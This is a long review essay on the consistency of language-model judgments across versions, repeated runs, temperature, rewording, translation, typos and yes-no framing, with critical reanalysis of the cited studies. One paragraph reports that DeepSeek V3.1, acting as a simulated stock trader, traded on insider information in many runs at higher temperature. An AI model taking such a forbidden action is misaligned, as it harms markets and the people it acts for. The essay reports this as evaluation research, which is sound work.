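A user who asks ChatGPT the same question a year later is probably asking a different model. In *Unstable Intelligence*, Cicek, Ulu and colleagues (2025) put 719 hypotheses from business research to ChatGPT, using GPT-3.5 in mid-2024 and GPT-5 mini in mid-2025. The number of correct answers per hypothesis correlated at 0.771 between the two years. The models tended to do well or badly on the same hypotheses, but they were far from interchangeable.

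Researchers can avoid unannounced changes to a model by requesting a dated release. In *Legal Decision Biases in GPT*, Bessis, Wills and colleagues (2026) asked dated releases of GPT-4o (May 2024) and GPT-5.2 (December 2025) to rate the guilt of defendants in six simplified Polish criminal cases, from 1 ("definitely innocent") to 10 ("definitely guilty"). When the incriminating evidence came first and the model gave a single rating at the end, GPT-4o's ratings averaged 3.54 and GPT-5.2's averaged 4.79. A company that switched from GPT-4o to GPT-5.2 would have received higher guilt ratings, on average, from the same prompts.

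Not every update has such an effect. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) cites a study in which GPT-3.5 Turbo's scores on a personality test stayed stable over about four months and two versions of the model. But it warns that evidence of a model's reliability no longer holds once a new version replaces it. That seems right, because nobody can tell in advance which judgments an update will affect.

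### Moral and factual questions

In *Mapping the Moral Foundations of Machines*, Oliver, Crawley and colleagues (2026) gave six chatbots 90 short descriptions of wrongdoing. The chatbots rated each on a five-point scale from "Not at all wrong" to "Extremely wrong" and justified the rating in a sentence. The researchers repeated the set five times within five hours. They measured the ratings' consistency with the intraclass correlation, which is close to 1 when nearly all the variation comes from lasting differences between the cases, and close to 0 when nearly all of it comes from changes between repetitions.

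The correlation ranged from 0.51 for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 0.77 for GPT-4. Oliver and colleagues also report Cronbach's alpha, which looks much better, at 0.84 to 0.94. But alpha describes the average of all five ratings, and it follows from the intraclass correlation ρ:

α = 5ρ / (1 + 4ρ)

For GPT-4, a ρ of 0.767 gives an α of 0.943. A user who asks once gets a single rating, so ρ is the relevant figure.

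Even that figure is hard to interpret. The researchers shuffled the cases between repetitions and presented them one after another in the same conversation, so some changes may be order effects. They report a temperature of zero, but they used the public chat applications, which don't normally let users set it. The correlation also depends on how much the cases differ. Gemini's was only 0.05 for cases about disloyalty, which could mean that its ratings changed a lot or that it rated all these cases about equally. These figures also aren't comparable with the human retest correlation of 0.66.

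Van Nuenen and Sachdeva directly counted how often verdicts on moral dilemmas from Reddit changed over three runs, and found rates of 4% to 13%. This measure is closer to what a user wants to know, but counting changes over three runs gives a higher figure than comparing two.

Cicek and colleagues tested consistency on factual questions by asking ChatGPT ten times, with the same prompt, whether each of a set of business hypotheses was true or false. In 2025, GPT-5 mini was right all ten times for 72.9% of the hypotheses and wrong all ten times for 13.9%, so it gave the same answer every time for 86.8%. In 2024, the figure for GPT-3.5 was 80.2%. PsyPost's *Artificial intelligence struggles to consistently evaluate scientific facts* gives 73% as the share of identical answers, but this leaves out the hypotheses on which the model was consistently wrong.

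GPT-5 mini's flip rate between two runs must be much lower than the remaining 13.2%, because 20% of the pairs of runs conflict if nine of ten answers agree, and 56% do if the answers split five to five. The rate was therefore about 3% to 7%. That falls between people's flip rates on the easy and the controversial kidney cases, but the tasks are too different to rank the model against people. Cicek and colleagues don't report the temperature either, so another researcher might get a different figure from the same model.

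### Labels and scores

Researchers have most often compared models with people on the task of labelling text. In an early and influential study, *ChatGPT outperforms crowd workers for text-annotation tasks*, Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli (2023) had GPT-3.5 Turbo sort tweets and news articles by features such as topic and political stance. They ran the model twice at each of two temperatures and gave the same instructions to crowd workers and trained research assistants.

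| Who labelled the texts | Average agreement |
|---|---|
| Two crowd workers | 56% |
| Two trained research assistants | 79% |
| Two runs of GPT-3.5 Turbo, temperature 1 | 91% |
| Two runs of GPT-3.5 Turbo, temperature 0.2 | 97% |

The figures compare one model's agreement with itself to agreement between different people, who may understand the instructions differently, so they suggest but don't show that a model is more consistent than a trained person. The study didn't have an assistant label the same tweets again some weeks later, which would be the equivalent test for people. We expect an assistant to agree with their own earlier labels more often than with a colleague's, though perhaps not 91% of the time.

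Models can lose their advantage in consistency when two different models are compared with two different people. *Large language models struggle with ethnographic text annotation* (2026) compared seven models with human coders who marked features such as singing or dancing in unison in descriptions of rituals. The average kappa was 0.233 between two models and 0.573 between two people.

*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) found that texts on which models disagree with one another also tend to divide people. Where different models largely agreed, subject experts agreed with one another 93% of the time. Where the models disagreed, agreement between experts fell to 60%, and agreement between other human coders fell by a similar amount. When a model gives one of these difficult texts the same label again, the text is still ambiguous.

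*Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (He, Leng and colleagues, 2025) tested whether replacing one person in a group of annotators with a model changes how well the group agrees. For film ratings, agreement changed so little that it counted as equivalent. For fact-checking labels, the test could not establish equivalence, but this doesn't show that the model behaved differently. The paper suggests that models are often more consistent because they weigh the available cues more stably, but its experiment doesn't test this explanation.

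Bessis and colleagues compared 720 guilt ratings from each model, made at temperature 1, with 715 that 120 people had given on the same task in an earlier experiment. Their statistics imply that GPT-5.2's ratings of the same case had a standard deviation of about 0.65 points on the ten-point scale, and GPT-4o's about 1 point. For the human ratings it was more than 2.5 points. The gap is large even though the models were not run at a low temperature, but the human figure again includes differences between people as well as each person's own inconsistency.

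Numerical ratings often repeat well in other work too. *Adding LLMs to the psycholinguistic norming toolbox* (2025), a guide to having models rate the properties of words, reports that the correlation between two runs is usually above 0.96. *Noise, Adaptation, and Strategy* (2025) found correlations above 0.99 between runs of simulated business decisions, such as how much stock to order. Even a small change still matters if it moves an essay across the pass mark. Norman and colleagues cite earlier studies of model judges in which two runs gave the same verdict more than 95% of the time at temperature 0, but as little as 70% of the time at temperature 1.

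### What a low temperature hides

Suppose a model answers in one word whether it was wrong to read a partner's messages, with a probability of 0.55 for "wrong" and 0.45 for "acceptable". At temperature 1, two runs will conflict almost half the time, and the chance that ten runs all agree is 0.3%. At a lower temperature T, the share of "wrong" answers becomes

p(T) = 0.55^(1/T) / (0.55^(1/T) + 0.45^(1/T))

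The table compares this model with one that favours "wrong" by 90 to 10.

| Temperature | "Wrong" answers, 55-to-45 model | Flip rate, 55-to-45 model | Flip rate, 90-to-10 model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 49.5% | 18% |
| 0.5 | 60% | 48% | 2.4% |
| 0.2 | 73% | 39% | under 0.01% |
| 0.1 | 88% | 21% | under 0.01% |
| 0.05 | 98% | 3.5% | under 0.01% |
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 0% |

At temperature zero, both models output "wrong" every time, apart from any effects of rounding. A user would see two equally firm verdicts, even though one model's probabilities are almost evenly split and a slight shift could reverse its answer. Temperature changes how the software uses the probabilities, but not the probabilities themselves. *LLM4Trust* (2026), which ran each test five times, found that lower temperatures made the answers identical more often but had no clear relation to accuracy.

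When a model answers in one word, temperature zero selects the verdict it gives most often. It may not do so when the model writes an explanation first. For example, a model might open its explanation in three ways, with probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, where the first always leads to "wrong" and the other two to "acceptable". At temperature 1, it answers "acceptable" 60% of the time, but at temperature zero it always takes the first opening and answers "wrong".

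Something like this may have happened in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026), which tested whether models acting as stock traders would trade on insider information. DeepSeek V3.1 did so in 5.3% of runs at temperature zero and 53.3% at temperature 0.6. Repeated sets of 300 runs differed by only 3 to 10 percentage points, so noise can't explain the increase. If the choice had depended on a single word, DeepSeek would have made the trade in nearly every run at zero, since it did so in most runs at 0.6. Testing only at temperature zero would have suggested that it rarely trades on insider information.

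Other results are much less sensitive to temperature. When Bessis and colleagues lowered it from 1 to 0.2, the average guilt ratings hardly changed, and the ratings at the two settings correlated at 0.996 for GPT-4o and 0.989 for GPT-5.2. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) found little difference across three temperatures in how often four models chose each of a set of values. Both results concern averages or totals, which can stay the same while individual answers vary.

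Running a model several times at its ordinary temperature and counting the answers shows its judgment better than one run at temperature zero. The number of runs needed depends on how divided the model is, and *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) suggests continuing until the estimate is precise enough. In the 90-to-10 case, the majority answer from five runs is the more probable one 99% of the time. In the 55-to-45 case, the majority answer from fifteen runs is the more probable one only about 65% of the time, and estimating the split to within five percentage points takes nearly 400 runs.

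## Paraphrases and translations

A model that gives the same verdict every time a user sends a prompt may still give a different one when the user rewords it. Moore and colleagues made the most direct comparison with people. They had GPT-4 generate about 8,000 questions on more than 300 topics, including paraphrases and translations. For example, one paraphrase of a question about whether euthanasia is morally acceptable opens with "In your view". The models they tested included GPT-4o and the largest versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3 then available. They also had 165 people in the United States answer English questions about controversial American topics. Of these, 81 answered all the paraphrases of a question, and 84 answered several different questions on one topic.

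Moore and colleagues conclude that large models are "as or more consistent" than people on both tests. They give numerical averages only for different questions on one topic, where 0 means identical answers and 0.46 is the worst possible score. People averaged 0.29, the chat version of Llama 3 averaged 0.19, and its base version averaged 0.12. A base model has only learned to predict text, while a chat model has had further training, called fine-tuning, to follow instructions and answer in ways people like. Charts of the paraphrase results also show that the large models are at least as consistent as people.

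Paraphrasing a question sometimes changes its meaning, in which case a different answer isn't inconsistent. Moore and colleagues read all the English paraphrases and removed only three of the 657 on controversial topics. For German, Chinese and Japanese, they relied on outside annotators, who judged that all the paraphrases had the same meaning in 69% of the sets. The English results are therefore more trustworthy.

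### How the inconsistency score works

The score starts from the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of answer probabilities, P, departs from another, Q:

KL(P‖Q) = p₁ ln(p₁/q₁) + p₂ ln(p₂/q₂) + …

This becomes infinite if P allows an answer that Q rules out. The Jensen-Shannon divergence avoids the problem by comparing both P and Q with their average, M:

JS(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M)

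To compare several answers, Moore and colleagues find the set of probabilities closest to all of them on average, called the centroid, and average the answers' distances from it. If one answer is a certain "yes" and the other a certain "no", the centroid is 50-50 and each answer's divergence from it is 0.216. The square root of 0.216 is 0.46, the maximum given in the paper. The same calculation with three possible answers gives 0.56, which also matches the paper. The published scores are evidently square roots, although the printed formula has no square root in it.

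The calculation uses 0 or 1 for people's answers and probabilities for the models'. The table shows how much this difference affects the score when a question has two wordings. Its figures are calculated from the formula, not taken from Moore and colleagues. The last column gives the average score if the same judge had to give one definite answer to each wording, as people did.

| Chance of "yes", first wording | Chance of "yes", second wording | Score from probabilities | Average score from single answers |
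|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| 90% | 10% | 0.32 | 0.38 |
| 95% | 55% | 0.18 | 0.21 |
| 55% | 45% | 0.035 | 0.23 |
| 55% | 55% | 0 | 0.23 |

A person who switches from "yes" to "no" scores 0.46. A model that moves from 55-45 to 45-55 scores 0.035, a thirteenth as much, although its preferred answer has also switched. In the last row, the wording has no effect, but an undecided judge who has to give definite answers still averages 0.23. The gap of 0.10 between people and the chat version of Llama 3 is small enough that the scoring alone could have produced it.

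Moore and colleagues acknowledge that yes-or-no answers probably exaggerate people's inconsistency. When they scored both people and models by entropy, using only the models' preferred answers, the gap narrowed. This comparison still favours the models somewhat, because a model's preferred answer doesn't vary by chance as a person's reply does.

Probabilities are still worth using because they distinguish two faults that can't be told apart by counting answers. If a model answers "yes" to half of the paraphrases, its probabilities show whether it was evenly split on every wording or certain of "yes" on some and "no" on others.

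The study also favours people because each participant answered all the paraphrases of a question in one survey, which took a median of two and a half minutes. Anyone who noticed that the questions were equivalent could repeat their first answer, while the models received each wording in a separate prompt. On the other hand, some participants may have clicked through carelessly, though the researchers excluded the 15% who failed attention checks. Nobody answered an identically worded question twice, so the study doesn't measure how much people's answers vary when the wording stays the same.

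Errors bias the comparison in both directions, so the safest reading is that large models of 2024 were about as consistent as people when a question was reworded. The study is too weak to show that they were more consistent.

### Controversial topics and base models

The average hides large differences between topics. The chat version of Llama 3 scored about 0.4 on euthanasia, close to the maximum, and 0 on women's rights. People's scores also varied by topic, from 0 to 0.44. The questions explain part of this variation. The euthanasia set asks whether the practice should be legal and whether people could misuse it if it were, and a person can coherently answer "yes" to both. In the women's rights set, which includes whether women should receive equal pay for equal work, a "yes" to each question supports the same side.

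Models were also more consistent on topics that GPT-4 had labelled uncontroversial, such as Thanksgiving and national parks, than on those it had labelled controversial. Llama 3 was more than twice as consistent, but GPT-4o was only 17% more consistent. The labels are rough, since annotators judged 77% of the topics labelled controversial to be controversial, but also 46% of those labelled uncontroversial. The human participants answered only controversial questions, so the study can't show whether people's consistency increases as much on uncontroversial ones.

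The most surprising result is that most base models were more consistent than their chat versions, although Llama 3 was an exception on paraphrases. Moore and colleagues couldn't explain this, because they had no access to the data used in fine-tuning. The inconsistency score itself may partly explain it. A model whose chance of "yes" swings from 67% to 33% has reversed its preferred answer, but it scores only 0.12, which was the average for the base version of Llama 3. Fine-tuning may push probabilities towards 0 and 1, so that each reversal raises the score more. If so, the base models' answers could change just as often as the chat models'.

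Two of the researchers describe the results differently. In Stanford HAI's *Can AI Hold Consistent Values?* (2024), Diyi Yang, the senior author, says that large models' answers were "pretty consistent" overall. Jared Moore, the first author, calls the models "incredibly inconsistent on controversial topics" and concludes that people shouldn't attribute values on those topics to them. Both descriptions fit the data, because Yang is describing the average and Moore the topics on which the models were least consistent. Moore adds that perfect consistency is often undesirable, because a model could usefully represent a range of views on a disputed question.

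### The same question in another language

Moore and colleagues also translated their questions into Chinese, German and Japanese. The large models were relatively consistent across the four languages, and slightly more consistent within English than within the others. The study has no human figure for comparison because the researchers found it hard to recruit people who spoke several of the languages.

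In *Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems*, Jin, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2024) tested 19 models in far more languages. They wrote 460 dilemmas in which a self-driving car with failed brakes must hit one of two groups, and translated them into 107 languages with Google Translate. The groups differed in age, sex, fitness, social status, number or species. The researchers measured how often each model spared the young over the old, humans over pets, and so on.

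The preferences varied with the language in every model. In most languages, for example, Llama 3.1 70B always spared humans over animals, but it did not always do so in a group that included Georgian and Filipino. For most models, the number of people who speak a language made no significant difference to how closely the model's choices matched people's. Some of the variation may come from the translations. The researchers had people check them in 44 of the 107 languages.

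Whether a model should give the same moral verdict in every language is open to dispute. Jin and colleagues compare its answers in each language with those of people in countries where that language is spoken, so a model can do well by answering differently in Japanese and in German. Moore and colleagues count such a difference as inconsistency, since they expect a bilingual person to answer a question and its translation the same way. The dispute hardly arises for factual questions, because facts such as the boiling point of water are the same in every language.

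In a separate check, Jin and colleagues gave two sizes of Llama 3 five paraphrases of each dilemma in 14 languages. Two paraphrases in the same language got the same answer 81% of the time, a flip rate of 19%, and the average kappa was 0.56. These figures don't measure agreement between translations. The flip rate is close to people's rate of roughly 20% on the controversial kidney choices, but the tests differed. Those people saw the same patients again in a new layout, and the car dilemmas include easier choices, such as one between a person and a dog.

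### Factual questions

According to *Same Question, Different Answers*, Elazar and colleagues showed in 2021 that the language models of the time often answered reworded factual queries inconsistently. In *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests* (2025), paraphrasing the questions of a science test lowered the accuracy of two small models by 6 to 10 percentage points. Each model has about 7 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), far fewer than leading models have.

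*Same Question, Different Answers* tests 13 models on two sets of factual questions and two sets of mathematics problems. The newest OpenAI model it tests is GPT-4.1. GPT-4.1-mini wrote the paraphrases, and the researchers discarded those that were too similar to the original or failed either of two automatic checks on meaning. People then reviewed about 1,250 pairs and judged the two questions to have exactly the same meaning in 92% to 98% of cases, depending on the test.

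GPT-4.1's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, depends on how the different wordings of each problem are counted. The model solved 94.0% of the problems in their original wording and averaged 89.7% across all wordings. It got more wordings right than wrong for 93.6% of problems. For most problems, then, it failed on only an occasional wording. A user who types a problem once, in their own words, can expect accuracy close to the 89.7% average.

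The average fell for all 13 models on this test, so the changes can't be purely random. One possible explanation is that the original problems were in the models' training text. Another is that some paraphrases were harder to follow, or had lost a detail that the checks missed. The averages on the factual tests changed less, and sometimes rose.

For factual questions, the study compares grades (correct, incorrect or not attempted), not the answers themselves. This misses some inconsistency, because a model that gives two different wrong dates for a battle in reply to two wordings counts as consistent. The study also counts changes between a wrong answer and no attempt, which are inconsistent but matter less because neither response was correct. GPT-3.5's grade on SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, differed between the original wording and the majority of wordings for 21.8% of questions.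 But it was right on only 9.1% of the originals and 6.8% by majority, so at least 5.9% of all questions, and probably more, moved between a wrong answer and no attempt.

A model that answers a question correctly but a paraphrase of it wrongly may know the answer and not retrieve it reliably, or it may be guessing. *Hallucination-R1* (2026) concentrates on these cases, and *Same Question, Different Answers* reaches a conclusion like the first about models that get at least one wording right. If a model picks at random between two candidate answers, it will get the next wording wrong for about half of the questions it first got right. When a study starts only from questions the model got right, any change of grade must be for the worse. To tell the two explanations apart, a researcher would have to include questions the model first got wrong and check whether its answers improve as often as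 they get worse.

*Same Question, Different Answers* found that having a model paraphrase the question recovers part of the lost accuracy. This resembles taking a majority vote over repeated runs, but varying the wording can also correct errors the model would make every time with the original prompt. The study used people only to check the paraphrases, so it can't show how often people who know a fact would get it wrong when the question is reworded.

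### Typos, slang and punctuation

Users also make spelling mistakes and skip punctuation. *When Noise Fabricates Bias* (Ryu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such errors affect model judges. Each judge read a question that invites a stereotype, such as which of two named employees lacked stamina, and a chatbot's reply to it, and decided whether the reply favoured one person, the other or neither. The researchers then introduced errors into the 3,822 replies, but not the questions, and counted how often each judge's verdict differed from the one it gave on the clean text.

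The table gives the flip rates at a moderate setting, which damages about 30% of words in the typo test. Ryu and colleagues cite earlier research that found nonstandard spellings in roughly a quarter of the words in real text messages.

| Judge | Missing punctuation and capitals | Slang and informal spelling | Typos | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-12B | 0.7% | 1.2% | 1.2% | 1.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.7% | 1.9% | 1.7% | 2.1% |
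| Qwen3-8B | 2.5% | 4.3% | 4.0% | 6.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.3% | 10.6% | 10.7% | 12.3% |

The two newest judges, GPT-5.4 and Gemma-4-12B, were hardly affected. GPT-5.4's flip rate barely depends on the type of damage, which is what we would expect if most of its flips were ordinary variation between runs. Comparing each judge with its own earlier verdict doesn't remove this variation, although Ryu and colleagues argue that it does. Measuring the variation would require a second run on the clean text.

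The weaker judges' verdicts flipped mostly from "neither" to one of the two people. With typos, Llama-3.1-8B changed 240 verdicts in this direction and only two in the other. For GPT-5.4 the counts were 30 and 24. Ryu and colleagues' explanation is that a judge must understand the whole reply to conclude that it favours nobody, whereas one legible fragment can be enough to suggest a side. A weak judge used to measure prejudice in online posts would therefore overestimate it.

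The typos also garbled the employees' names, so a judge may sometimes have matched a damaged name to the wrong person. The researchers did not check whether people could still understand the corrupted replies. A human reader might also have changed some of these verdicts.

### How much of the sensitivity comes from the scoring

*Same Question, Different Answers* cites a finding by Sclar and colleagues that trivial changes to a prompt's format could move a model's accuracy by up to 76 percentage points. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue that much of this sensitivity comes from how researchers score the answers.

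Software that scores multiple-choice tests often takes the listed option with the highest probability as the model's answer, regardless of what the model would write. If a prompt leads the model to begin with a full sentence, the software may be comparing options that the model was very unlikely to write at that point. Other scoring programs search the reply for an exact string and mark "four" wrong when the answer key has "4". In both cases, a new prompt can change the score without changing the answer a user would get.

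Hua and colleagues ran seven models on six tests with twelve prompt templates, which varied the instructions and the answer format but not the questions. On ARC-Challenge, a science test, Gemma 2's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% across templates under the usual scoring, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. When a model judge graded the replies against the correct answer, the standard deviation fell to about half a point. The average correlation between the four open models' rankings under different templates also rose, from 0.30 to 0.92. On the mathematics test, where the usual scoring program already recognised equivalent expressions, its results were nearly as stable as the model judge's.

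This is convincing evidence that crude scoring had exaggerated the problem. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) also supports this conclusion. It keeps the probability method but scores several phrasings of each option and uses the best one, which consistently narrowed the performance gaps it measured. Adding phrasings only for the correct option would have inflated scores by 5 to 9 points, so the wrong options need them too.

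But a stable average can hide changes in individual answers. Hua and colleagues had people grade a sample of replies, and the grade was the same under all twelve templates for 73% of questions. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the figure was only 52%. These figures cover twelve templates, so they can't be compared directly with a flip rate between two. The kappa values in the study, 0.81 overall and 0.67 on GPQA, allow a conversion:

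flip rate = (1 − κ) × 2a(1 − a)

Here a is the share of correct replies. The second factor is at most one half, so the grades under two templates differed for no more than about 9% of questions overall and 16% on GPQA.

The best result in that check was on SimpleQA, where GPT-4.1-mini's grades were identical across all templates for 88% of questions. This is less impressive than it looks, because the model got only 15.7% of SimpleQA questions right in *Same Question, Different Answers*. Most of the matching grades must therefore have been for wrong answers, which could have differed from one template to the next.

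The apparent conflict between the two studies largely disappears when averages are considered separately from individual answers. *Same Question, Different Answers* also found that average accuracy usually moved by no more than five points, although individual grades changed often. Like the other study, it avoided rigid scoring, by grading factual answers for correctness and treating equivalent numbers as equal. It also reworded the questions, which is a bigger change than putting new instructions around an unchanged question. Larger changes, such as negating the question or retelling a story from another person's point of view, have effects of their own.

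Other researchers still treat sensitivity as a real property of models. *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (2026) describes a model as a mathematical function and uses a Taylor expansion to estimate how much its output changes, based on the size of the change in its input and how steeply the function responds there. On this view, two prompts with the same meaning can get different answers because the model computes with their numerical representations, which may differ, and better scoring can't remove that difference.

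Using a model as the judge does not always solve the problem either. *Stability-Aware Prompt Optimization for Clinical Data Abstraction* (2026) cites findings from the ProSA framework that tests scored by model judges can be especially sensitive to the prompt on complex reasoning tasks, and that larger models are not always more robust. Judging whether a reply matches a known answer, as in Hua and colleagues' study, is easier than judging the quality of an argument. The judge's instructions are also a prompt. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) compared 50 such prompts and found no reliable relation between their length and how well different judges agreed.

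How much the wording matters also depends on the task. GPT-4.1's average accuracy fell by 0.9 points on SimpleQA and by 4.3 on the school mathematics problems. *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection* (2026) tested different kinds of rewording, such as changes of vocabulary or sentence structure, on 120 tasks with five models. It found that the right changes could improve performance considerably, and that the kind that helped varied by task. Some of that gain is probably luck, since the best of many prompts will look better than the original even if their scores differ only by chance.

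*When Protection Overrides Consequences* (October 2026) tested choices without a correct answer. Four models decided what to do in small emergencies, such as whether to get a dog or a watercolour painting out of the rain first. Another model reworded the prompts, and 262 of the 285 new versions passed checks on their meaning. The rewording produced no statistically reliable shift in the models' overall tendencies. As with accuracy, though, the overall rate could have stayed the same while individual choices changed in both directions.

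## Yes-no wording, option order and option labels

"Was it wrong to read my partner's messages?" and "Was it all right to read my partner's messages?" are about the same act, but a "yes" to the first means the opposite of a "yes" to the second. Anyone with a settled opinion has to answer "yes" to one and "no" to the other. A judge with a yes-no bias tends to give the same answer to both, regardless of what it means.

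In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) looked for this bias in people and in GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and the chat version of Llama 3.1. Their first study compared the four models with a representative sample of 285 people from the US on 22 dilemmas. Thirteen were moral dilemmas, such as whether to blow the whistle on unethical practices, and nine were problems that set self-interest against the good of a group, such as whether to save water in a drought (Dolan, 2025, *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*).

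On the moral dilemmas, the models endorsed inaction more often than people did. People tend to prefer allowing harm to causing it by acting, which psychologists call omission bias, so the models exaggerated a human pattern. But when a question asks whether to do something, "no" means doing nothing, so a model that merely leaned towards the word "no" would also appear to prefer inaction.

The second study, with 474 people, separated a bias towards inaction from a bias towards answering "no" by adding logically equivalent questions in which "yes" and "no" traded places. 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For 'Good' Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* gives an example in which you are on an important call and your roommate has a serious problem. One version asks whether you leave the call to help, and the other asks whether you stay on the call rather than help. Most of the models had both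 biases. In a third study, with 491 people, Cheung and colleagues found the same two biases on everyday dilemmas adapted from a Reddit forum.

The yes-no bias is the difference, in percentage points, between support for an action when "yes" means taking it and when "no" does. If a model supports helping the roommate 60% of the time when "yes" means helping and 80% when "no" does, the bias is 20 points. On the everyday dilemmas, 404 Media reports an average bias of 4.6 points for people and between 9.8 and 33.7 for the four models. These are gaps between averages, so they give only the minimum share of verdicts that flipped. For the worst model, at least a third of verdicts depended on whether "yes" or "no" meant taking the action. People showed much less of this bias, but wording can still affect their judgments, as the philosophers' answers to the disaster problem showed.

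In an earlier version of their paper, Cheung and colleagues named GPT-4o as the only model that did not lean towards "no" in the second study. The published abstract says only that "most" models did. Any exception was probably partial, because even the lowest of the four figures on the everyday dilemmas is about twice the human figure.

The preference for inaction was strongest in questions about helping others. According to 404 Media, people chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether or not it required them to act. The models also chose it about half the time when it required action, but 99.25% of the time when it didn't. If those figures are right, the models' greater altruism in the first study came almost entirely from cases where the altruistic option was to do nothing.

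A preference for inaction isn't inconsistent in itself, since many people sincerely believe that doing harm is worse than allowing it. But that belief is no reason to value helping others more when helping requires no change, and no similar belief would justify the yes-no bias.

### Fine-tuning as the likely source

In their fourth study, Cheung and colleagues compared three versions of Llama 3.1. The chat version showed both biases strongly. The base version showed neither, nor did Centaur, which other researchers had fine-tuned on data from psychology experiments. So fine-tuning doesn't always produce the biases, but training a model to be a good chatbot seems to. Centaur had learned to reproduce people's choices, so it's not very surprising that it behaved more like people.

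The evidence comes from a single family of models, and Cheung and colleagues say only that the biases "likely arise" from fine-tuning. OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish the base versions of GPT-4o and Claude, so outsiders can't repeat the comparison on them. The evidence does fit Moore and colleagues' finding that most base models answered more consistently than their chat versions, although part of that difference may come from the study's scoring method.

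Companies fine-tune chatbots partly on people's ratings of individual answers. Maier told Dolan that such ratings are not enough to detect these biases. A cautious "no" may look sensible to a rater who sees only that answer and can't tell that the model would also have said "no" to the opposite question. Maier also cautioned that the study did not test whether biased advice changes what users decide.

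### "They should" and "they should not"

Elkins and Chun (2026), in *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance*, ran a similar test with statements instead of questions. Their January 2026 audit covered 16 models and 14 dilemmas, including whether a hospital may override a patient's refusal of treatment. Each model had to agree or disagree with "They should do X" and, separately, with "They should not do X". Two longer versions also mentioned the goal that X would serve. Each model answered every version 30 times at temperature 0.7, which gave about 27,000 decisions.

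Elkins and Chun counted both agreement with "should" and disagreement with "should not" as support for the action. Four small models, with 1 to 4 billion parameters, supported the action 24% of the time when the wording was "should" and 77% when it was "should not". This 53-point difference is larger than any that 404 Media reports for the models Cheung and colleagues tested. With the longer wording, support rose to 100%.

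The 24% and 77% differ because the small models rejected about three quarters of the proposals on average, almost regardless of whether the wording included "not". They disagreed with 76% of the proposals that said "should" and with 77% of those that said "should not".

A person who thinks that an act is permissible but optional can reject both "they should" and "they should not" without contradiction. Elkins and Chun acknowledge this objection to the test, but when people coded 198 of the responses by hand, only one response explicitly said that the action was merely permissible. That weakens the objection but does not remove it, because a model that has to agree or disagree has little reason to say that an action is optional. The coding also showed that counting answers as agreement or disagreement overstates real support for the actions by 38%, since some responses hedged or declined to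 take a side. In 13% of the coded responses, the reasoning contradicted the stated decision.

The twelve larger models were mostly steadier, though several still shifted substantially. Agreement between models fell from 73% under "should" to 59% under "should not". Repeating part of the test at temperature zero did not reduce the shifts, so random sampling didn't cause them. Across all four wordings, the version of Grok 4.1 that reasons before it answers was 57% less sensitive to wording than the version that doesn't. The audit had no human participants, so it can't show how many people would also reject both statements.

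### Response biases in surveys

Survey researchers have studied such patterns in people for decades. They call the tendency to agree with any statement acquiescence bias, and by one estimate its size is about 10%. *Do LLMs Exhibit Human-like Response Biases?* (Tjuatja et al., 2023) tested whether language models share this and four other human response biases. The models' answers changed with the wording, but not in any consistent human-like pattern. They also changed with typos, which hardly affect people's answers. The models were from the generation of GPT-3 and Llama 2, so the finding is mainly of historical interest.

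Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, objected that Tjuatja and colleagues had tested acquiescence with questions such as "wouldn't you say you are more of a sharer of news", where the meaning of a "yes" isn't always clear. Braun instead asked five models thousands of questions about legal texts in English, German and Polish, each in several forms. A neutral form offered two options, such as "valid" and "void". Other forms asked whether a clause was valid, whether the model agreed that it was valid, and whether it disagreed.

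In English, models chose the second option 31% to 203% more often when a plain yes-or-no question replaced the neutral form and that option became "no". There was no clear pattern in German or Polish. Braun concludes that models tend to answer "no" in English whatever "no" means, whereas people tend to agree.

The answers to the "disagree" questions don't support this conclusion. In that form, "no" means the first option, but Braun compares the number of "no" answers with how often the model had chosen the second option. Comparing the "agree" and "disagree" forms with each other is more informative. A consistent judge would say "yes" to exactly one of the two for each text, so half of its answers would be "yes". The table gives the shares calculated from Braun's counts for the 3,394 English questions.

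| Model | "Yes" to "Do you agree?" | "Yes" to "Do you disagree?" | "Yes" overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67% | 59% | 63% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 42% | 78% | 60% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 75% | 53% | 64% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 38% | 92% | 65% |
| GPT-4o | 42% | 57% | 49% |

Four of the five models said "yes" too often, and GPT-4o came close to an even split. This doesn't establish acquiescence, because the prompts always printed "Yes" before "No", and a preference for whichever option came first would produce the same result. Such a preference could also explain why the models chose "valid" over "void" so often in the neutral form. Researchers have to vary the words and their order separately to tell which one the models prefer.

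### Labels and positions

*The moral machine experiment on large language models* (Takemoto, 2024) gave four models self-driving-car dilemmas like those of Jin and colleagues. Each model had to reply "Case 1" or "Case 2". Most of the models chose to spare humans over pets and larger groups over smaller ones, as people do.

Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, repeated the experiment with Llama 2 7B on 50,000 scenarios and got almost the same results. Changing the labels to "(A)" and "(B)" often reversed the model's preferences. Swapping the labels while leaving the scenarios in place also shifted the preferences noticeably, as did swapping both the labels and the scenarios.

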